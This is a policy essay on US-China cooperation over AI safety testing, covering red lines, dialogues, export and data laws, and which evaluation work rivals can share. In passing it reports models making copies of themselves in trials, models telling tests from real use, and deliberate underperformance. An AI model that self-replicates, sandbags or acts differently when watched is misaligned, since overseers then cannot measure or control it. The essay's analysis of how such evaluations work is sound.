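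A written red line leaves open how to measure whether a model has crossed it, and the red line on self-replication shows that the verdict can depend on the measure. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials respectively. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab found no red line crossed in its own tests. The two results don't really contradict each other, because the Fudan team counted the line as crossed once a model had produced a live, separate copy of itself, while Shanghai AI Lab draws its red lines at unacceptable outcomes. But a minister who had endorsed a ban on self-replicating AI could not tell from these two results whether anyone had broken it.

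The dialogues are not known to have produced a joint test, and their influence is easier to see in language. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI built their risk framework around red lines, and the channel the governments agreed on two years after the Venice meeting resembles the incident reporting that meeting called for. The scientists may have helped make these ideas familiar in Beijing, but both ideas were common enough by then to have come from elsewhere.

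The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a research agenda from May 2025 that came out of a conference in Singapore, whose organisers included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. One of its three parts covers assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, secure facilities for evaluation, and better measurement science. The paper also argues that rivals can gain from sharing some safety work, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information, which bears directly on the US-China talks. The analogy is only partly helpful, because a good test for hacking ability contains hacking tasks that a rival could misuse, while information about an engine failure carries no similar risk.

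Chinese experts have also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. About thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to its advisory panel, and Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the 2025 edition. That edition describes existing evaluations as mostly spot checks that can miss hazards, and the 2026 edition warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report reviews evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so a joint test is outside its scope, but it gives both sides a shared account of what the tests can't yet do. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report when arguing that managing AI risks had become a global problem.

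Concordia AI's forums have come closer than the official dialogue to producing something testers can use. Foreign experts discussed the framework for open-weight models at Concordia's workshops, but it is still Chinese guidance with outside comments, not a joint standard. It does address questions that the official dialogue hasn't publicly reached, such as how early an open model needs extra precautions.

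### Whether sharing test practice is worth it

Sheehan leans towards using the official dialogue to share good practice in testing for threats that cross borders. Christina Knight and Scott Singer also see room for this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects China to act in bad faith, and favours narrow talks combined with pressure. Xiao also wants narrow talks, and nobody in this dispute proposes a grand bargain. They disagree about whether a short agenda should include testing and whether pressure helps.

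The case for sharing depends on there being dangers that threaten both countries, and misuse by criminals or terrorists is the best candidate. The experts whom Lim and Kok consulted also saw room for cooperation on common weaknesses in cybersecurity. Yet on returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States had to keep its lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used for cyber attacks. If the danger comes mainly from one country's products, the other has less reason to help with anything except restricting them. But this seems too simple for models with downloadable weights, because a criminal can use Kimi K3.1 Pro against a hospital in Chengdu as readily as against one in Chicago. Beijing therefore has its own reasons to want to know how capable the model is at hacking.

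Sharing also has to lead to safer models, which is harder to show. Better measurement helps only if a developer or regulator acts on the result. Moonshot's limits on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability are the closest example, but it's unclear whether the Western test of K3 prompted them. There is nothing to judge yet from the government talks.

McGuire's objection centres on bad faith, which could mean that Chinese officials would use the talks to seek relief from export controls, that they would learn American methods without revealing their own, or that they would send people with no authority to change anything. The Geneva talks give some support to the worry about export controls. The September talks give less, since they left out the chip controls. The worry about authority is reasonable even if Sheehan is right about who holds power.

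Sheehan expects the most important safety measures to be domestic and doubts that either country will act because the other has promised to, so this position requires less trust than it might seem to. On this view, an American tester might explain how to catch a model that deliberately underperforms, and a Chinese regulator would use the method because it doesn't want to be fooled either. If China later broke a promise, the breach would do little damage if the Americans had not relied on it. The danger is in what the method itself reveals, which varies greatly from one test to another.

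Supporters of dialogue face a more awkward question about what it adds to publication. Shanghai AI Lab used British test software without any agreement, and anyone can read the guidance of the international network of safety institutes for free. Talks would add most on matters that public documents don't cover, such as explaining an odd result, comparing private tests or discussing a model before its release. These exchanges also require the most trust. A dialogue limited to harmless material might be safe but achieve very little, so the case for it depends on whether the early meetings lead to more useful ones.

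McGuire's alternative assumes that pressure improves China's behaviour or at least doesn't end the talks. There is some evidence that the talks can survive it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and three days later Xi still called for closer communication on AI risks. But there is no public sign that the pressure achieved anything on testing. If Cai is right about what China would refuse, pressing it to adopt American tests would probably fail, although pressing it to report incidents might work.

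The incident channel may provide the first good evidence of whether China talks in good faith. Suppose ten serious incidents at Chinese laboratories become public in the channel's first two years. If Beijing had told Washington about eight of them beforehand, it would be hard to argue that China only talks in bad faith. If it had reported none, Sheehan's hopes for more sensitive exchanges would look premature. Incidents at American laboratories would have to be counted too, since Washington could also fail to report, and the count would miss any incident that both governments kept secret.

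Sheehan's view would also gain support if technical staff from the CAC or CNCERT attended a working group on testing and a method from it later appeared in a Chinese standard. If Chinese delegates demanded access to chips as a condition for such a group, or if China agreed to discuss tests only after a specific threat, that would support McGuire's view. So far outsiders can't tell which view fits better, because neither government has said who attends the technical talks or what they discuss.

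## Laws and security concerns that limit exchange

An evaluator can break the law by sharing a test even when both governments want their experts to talk. Under American export law, whether an evaluator may share material depends mainly on whether it is public, what it covers and who receives it. Chinese law limits which foreign nonprofits may work in the country and what data may leave it. Since October 2026, Chinese companies have also had to register before they transfer certain AI technology abroad.

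### American export rules and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technical know-how under the Export Administration Regulations. Emailing a file to someone in Beijing, or explaining a method to them on a video call, counts as an export. Showing controlled know-how to a Chinese citizen in a California office can also count, as a *deemed export*.

The regulations don't cover unclassified material that anyone can get without restriction, such as from a public website or at an open conference. They also don't cover *fundamental research*, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and which scientists have not agreed to keep secret. Shanghai AI Lab could therefore build its tests on American benchmarks without anyone applying for a licence. But many of the best tests are secret, so they don't count as published material, and sharing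 them can raise legal problems.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the Commerce Department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send most listed Chinese organisations anything the regulations cover, including ordinary items that other Chinese customers can receive without one. Besides BAAI, the department listed Huawei and the AI company SenseTime in 2019 and the developer Z.ai in January 2025. BAAI has worked with CAICT, and Z.ai with Concordia AI, so a foreign evaluator can easily end up working with a listed organisation.

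Listing doesn't forbid conversation or co-authorship. An American can discuss a published paper with someone from BAAI, but should check before describing an unpublished method.

The list also changes, so a partner that is unlisted when a project begins may be listed by the time the test is ready. In June 2026 the Commerce Department held off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but in November it suspended that extension for a year. A researcher dealing with a spin-off from a listed institute may need to ask a lawyer which rule applies at the time.

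Graylin and colleagues heard requests for removal from such lists more often than any other request in Shanghai in July 2026. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against American designations they considered unjustified, while Huawei had accepted its own as permanent. Chinese contacts presented delisting as a small concession that would show goodwill. Because delisting would also restore access to American technology, it is a small concession mainly from the Chinese point of view.

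The Shenzhen bulletin reported that in August the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit their work with organisations on its "1286 list", which names foreign institutions it associates with improper influence on research. A university that depends on Pentagon money might drop an evaluation project, even if it is legal, to avoid explaining it to an auditor.

### The exemption for standards work

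American companies once stayed away from some standards meetings because they feared breaking the law by discussing technology in front of Huawei. The Commerce Department responded in 2020 with an exemption for Huawei, extended it to other listed organisations in 2022 and revised it in 2024. It has three main conditions:

- The software or know-how must be of a kind that the regulations control only lightly, apart from some encryption technology.
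- The person sharing it must do so for work on a standard, such as drafting or revising it.
- The participants must intend to publish the resulting standard.

The drafting meeting can be closed, so a Microsoft delegate could propose a way of scoring jailbreaks to a committee that includes a Huawei engineer, provided the method met the first condition. The exemption probably wouldn't cover helping the engineer with Huawei's own model afterwards. American policy also generally treats standards as voluntary, so a company should take advice before relying on the exemption for a compulsory standard, such as the one TC260 plans for AI agents.

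The EU and Britain have their own export controls on technology with civilian and military uses, with exceptions for public information and basic scientific research. American rules can also apply to material from the United States, so a team in London that received an unpublished test from California can't assume it may send the test to Beijing.

### Three tests and two institutes

Suppose an American researcher wants to share a benchmark that anyone can download, a secret set of 500 reasoning questions, and a secret test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The two possible recipients are BAAI and a university laboratory that is on none of the American lists.

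| Material | Unlisted laboratory | BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | No export licence | No export licence |
| Secret reasoning questions | Probably no licence, after a check of their legal category | Licence needed if the regulations cover them |
| Secret biological misuse test | Possibly a licence; legal advice first | Legal advice first, and a licence if the regulations cover it |

Sharing a published benchmark is legally simple as long as the researcher sends only what is public. Including private notes on how to get a higher score complicates the exchange, because the notes could count as unpublished know-how.

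For the reasoning questions, a lawyer would first ask whether they are "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, among other things. Five hundred logic puzzles hardly fit that description, but a package that includes testing software and advice on improving a model might. If the regulations do cover the package, it probably belongs in the lowest category of control. The university could then receive it without a licence, unless the researcher knew of a prohibited use such as work on weapons, but BAAI would need one.

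Publishing the questions would remove the licensing problem but make them useless as a secret test. A provision also allows researchers to send unpublished manuscripts and datasets to foreign co-authors if they intend to publish them. It could cover a joint paper with BAAI, but a lawyer should confirm that the plan to publish is real and includes the questions.

The biological test is the hardest case because its contents may be controlled regardless of who receives them. It might consist of 300 faulty laboratory procedures with a corrected version of each. If some corrections explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen, the researcher may need a licence to share them even with the unlisted university. US law also forbids American citizens to knowingly support a biological weapons programme anywhere. If any of the material is classified, an ordinary export licence doesn't authorise sharing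 it. The researcher should get advice before the first detailed conversation, since a spoken explanation can also be an export.

### Access to American models and the use of Chinese ones

Export law can also interrupt a test by cutting off access to the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign users from two American AI models, according to the Shenzhen bulletin. By 6 July it had withdrawn its order on Anthropic's models. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that the short ban on one of them, Fable 5, did lasting damage to foreign users' trust. An evaluator in Shanghai or London comparing Fable 5 with a Chinese model would have had to stop, without knowing whether the same version would come back.

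In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry strongly objected. CAISI is part of a civilian agency and has to run Chinese models to test them, so it would need an exception if the order covered research.

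### Foreign nonprofits in China

China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations has been in force since January 2017, and the police administer it. A foreign nonprofit can open an office in mainland China if an approved Chinese body in its field agrees to supervise it. Without an office, it can run a temporary activity for up to a year through a Chinese partner, which must notify the police at least 15 days beforehand.

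The partner must be a government body, an official mass organisation, a public institution or a registered social organisation. If METR wanted to teach a two-week course in Shanghai on testing agents, it could partner with a public university but not with DeepSeek, which is a company. Concordia AI might not qualify either. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes it as a social enterprise, which isn't one of the four types in the law.

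The law also bars people and organisations in China from accepting funding or commissions from a foreign nonprofit for activities there unless the nonprofit has registered or filed. If a Californian nonprofit paid ten graduate students in Beijing to write test questions without doing either, the students could get into legal trouble.

Universities have more freedom because the law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, hospitals, and science and engineering research institutes to other rules. Oxford and Tsinghua could therefore run a joint evaluation without the police filing, though they would still have to follow the rules on academic exchange. A Chinese lawyer would need to determine whether METR counts as such an institute, but METR can download a Chinese model and test it in California without settling that question.

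### Joint data, secrets and software flaws

Teams that run a joint test will want to exchange logs, but Chinese law treats some logs much more strictly than others. Rules from March 2024 exempt academic cooperation data from the main export procedures if it contains no personal information or "important data", a category for data that could endanger national security or the public interest. Questions that testers wrote themselves, and a model's answers to them, will usually qualify for this exemption.

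Chinese data-export rules can restrict the sharing of real chatbot conversations, which may contain personal information. A Chinese company that sent ordinary personal information on 150,000 people abroad in a year would generally need either a standard contract filed with the authorities or a certificate. It would need a security assessment by the CAC if the information covered more than a million people, or at least 10,000 if it was sensitive. A joint study of how people use chatbots for medical advice could quickly reach the 10,000 threshold, so researchers would do better to write realistic conversations themselves or exchange only totals.

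Secrecy law is harder to plan around because its limits are vague. Since May 2024, the state secrets law has also required government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. The counter-espionage law, which China widened in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests". A foreign researcher who asked a CAC official for the undisclosed questions in the CAC's chatbot tests could put the official at risk, even if the researcher only wanted to compare methods. It's safer to ask which subjects the tests cover and let the official decide how much to say.

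A hacking test raises another problem if it uncovers a previously unknown flaw. Chinese rules from 2021 prohibit anyone from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. The maker must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days, and the ministry passes such reports to CNCERT. If Chinese and British testers jointly ran an agent against a Chinese-made router and the agent found a new way in, the Chinese team could tell the manufacturer but not its British partners, who might already have the details in the shared logs. The British team would worry about Chinese agencies learning of the flaw before anyone had fixed it. Testing only on known flaws reduces this risk, though an agent may still find a new one.

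### China's AI export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), took comments until 15 November, but registration began at once and lasts until the revised list takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. It must name the recipient and country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the price.

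*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Beijing's proposal on AI exports would cover overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for software to query a model online. This distinction between receiving a model and using it is the important one for evaluators.

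Suppose Moonshot wanted UK AISI to test its next model before release:

| Way of giving access | Position under the proposed controls | Drawback for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Online access through an API | Outside the controls | Moonshot can see the questions and filter the answers |
| Private copy of the weights on a British server | Registration now, and later a licence if the model contains restricted technology | Possible delay |
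| Public release of the weights | Automatic licence if the technology is restricted | The test comes too late to affect the release |

The private copy would be best for testing but is the most likely to cause legal trouble. With online access, UK AISI could at least run the questions it is willing to reveal.

The ministry has promised automatic licences for several other activities, including work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. Xinhua quoted the ministry's spokesperson as saying that these approvals would be almost immediate and that most AI technology could still leave China freely. The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Because both countries' export rules make allowances for standards work, a committee such as SC 42 is one of the safer places to exchange a test method.

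The draft is much stricter about hacking tools. It would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The ministry's spokesperson said such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and might reach non-state groups. A Chinese laboratory that had built an agent that writes new malware to test a company's defences might be unable to send the agent to a British partner. It is less clear whether the draft would cover a list of hacking tasks without the agent.

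The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreign evaluators were unlikely to get access to these systems anyway, so this part of the draft would affect them little.

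Early practice has been lenient. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which said DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within six days. Concordia AI called its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight". But two well-known companies are a small sample, and registering is easier than getting a licence. Beijing's motives may also go beyond safety. When China added battery technologies to the list in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* took it as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. If officials come to see the best Chinese models the same way, they could tighten the rules for commercial reasons.

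### Partners with police or intelligence ties

The leaders of WG9, TC260's AI safety group, include people from security agencies, and the evidence about these agencies varies. One vice-chair, Sheng Xiaobao, works for a research institute of the police ministry, so that link is official and public.

Another vice-chair, Hou Yuanwei, comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western security researchers have long identified as part of the Ministry of State Security. The American company Recorded Future set out the case in 2017 and argued that the ministry influenced when the centre's vulnerability database published serious flaws. The identification is widely accepted outside China, but it doesn't show that Hou is an intelligence officer or that anyone in WG9 reports members' discussions to the ministry. AI Safety in China, which reported the appointments,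 gives only the affiliations.

Security agencies also have ordinary reasons to work on AI safety. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security published advice for the Chinese public on using OpenClaw safely, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The phrase drew more than a million views on a Chinese social network. American and British intelligence agencies also advise on AI security, and the National Security Agency has a formal role in American testing.

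China's intelligence law requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a university professor could come under the same pressure as a police researcher. Foreign evaluators should therefore not rely too much on affiliations. Even if every vice-chair of WG9 were an academic, evaluators should assume that anything said there could reach the Chinese state, and decide on that basis what to bring. They could bring a proposal for testing an agent's emergency stop, but not a list of prompts that make GPT-6.2 Astra write working attack code.

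Li raises a different worry, that a Western co-author can't always tell whether the position of a Chinese colleague at a state-linked partner such as CAICT reflects independent analysis or official instructions. This matters more for a policy paper than for a test result, which anyone with the model and the logs can check.

### How a test can teach the danger it measures

A good test of a dangerous ability contains some of the knowledge it tests for. An evaluator could use the 300 corrected laboratory procedures in the example to check whether a model can troubleshoot biological work, but a person stuck on one of those procedures could also use them. Removing the answers would only partly reduce this risk, because the choice of questions shows which steps experts consider difficult.

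A testing method can be sensitive even when the test questions aren't. Suppose a model solves 12 of 100 hacking tasks at first, and 30 after a tester finds a better way to prompt it. The second figure is a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve, but attackers could use the same prompt, and a rival developer could use it to improve its own product.

Finally, a developer can use the test score as a target. A military laboratory that wanted a model for cyber attacks could train ten versions, run a borrowed test on each and keep the one that scored highest. It would learn which training worked without having to design its own test.

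Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by exchanging results instead of tests. An American and a Chinese institute could each write 100 secret biology questions, run them on the same eight open models, and swap the scores. If the two rankings nearly matched, the tests would probably be measuring similar things. If a model ranked second on one test and last on the other, the institutes would know where to look for a problem, though they might not be able to explain it without revealing some questions. They would also have to keep the rankings private, since an attacker could use them to choose which model to download.

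### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of safety work against four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

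| Area | Example | Main risks they identify |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware or security; a partner hides a flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | States bend the process to their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Building shared computers or testing software | A partner misuses or tampers with it |
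| Evaluations | Testing for hacking ability | Prompting methods and test content help a rival |

They judged that cooperation would be less challenging on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They didn't rank the areas within each pair or advise against cooperating on the harder two.

Differences within an area matter at least as much as those between areas. Bucknall and colleagues think that sharing testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect probably reveals nothing sensitive, while a shared computing cluster could help a partner build weapons. They see little danger in working together on evaluations for false or biased answers, or on the basic science of measurement. They also mention early evidence that testers can run an evaluation in a secure environment without exposing the questions. An evaluator planning a project with a Chinese institute will find it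 more useful to apply the four risks to the particular test than to rely on the general ranking.

The analysis doesn't try to measure the benefits of exchange, which a government would also want to know. Agreeing on a definition may be safe because it achieves little, while comparing hacking tests could be risky and still worth doing. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that promote or convene international dialogue, including the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their conclusions are cautious, but an American export control official might have given the same risks more weight.

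Sceptics in Washington could object even to protocols. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese actors have used international telecommunications standards to their own advantage against foreign companies in China, but consider such misuse the exception. Graylin and colleagues describe a broader objection, that Beijing gives up little by agreeing to shared standards while Washington helps to legitimise a safety agenda centred on controlling speech. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to reject every arrangement, because jointly recognised tests could give each side a new way to check on the other without requiring trust. This argument holds for a shared test of malware, but not for a test that counts criticism of the Chinese government as a failure, which would legitimise the speech controls that concern the sceptics.

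Chinese experts whom Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Several argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut back on testing. This is probably partly true for the largest models. But a chip shortage doesn't explain why Chinese developers publish so few safety results, since publishing the score from a completed test takes no more chips.

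Several of the same people, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The idea fits the "protocols" category and would suit China's preference for the United Nations, but nobody has a way to measure deception that is as settled as counting fuel rods is for nuclear inspectors.

### Language, money, visas and staff

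Even experts who speak good English may mean different things by the same term. To address this, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University published a glossary of AI terms used in national security in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. Li considers it more precise than anything the US government has produced, but notes that no mechanism feeds its definitions into NIST's standards work. An evaluator can still use it when drafting a test plan to check that both teams mean the same thing by a word such as "autonomous".

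The glossary came out of a dialogue that began in 2019 and has had twelve rounds, funded by the private foundations Berggruen and Minderoo. Private funding has helped the dialogue survive changes of government, but it leaves such work dependent on a few donors. Li urges Congress not to make research funding conditional on avoiding Chinese partners. Such a condition could end an American university's joint test with a Chinese partner, even if export law allows the test.

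Visa rules affect who can attend a meeting or work in a partner's laboratory. A 2020 US presidential proclamation suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian technology for its military. Britain requires Chinese researchers in some sensitive fields to obtain a security certificate before they apply for a visa. A Chinese specialist might therefore be able to discuss a test online but not to spend three months running it in London. Organisers can avoid some of these restrictions by meeting in a third country, as they did in Singapore in 2025.

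The shortage of people may be harder to fix. Chinese developers mostly treat safety as regulatory compliance, according to Graylin, so they may have nobody free to spend a month comparing methods with a foreign institute. CnAISDA has no known staff of its own. Concordia AI, which does much of the work of connecting the two sides, announced in spring 2026 that it would hire seven people over the following months for research, events and testing. If several Western institutes each proposed a joint test in the same quarter, many of the requests would go to the same few people.
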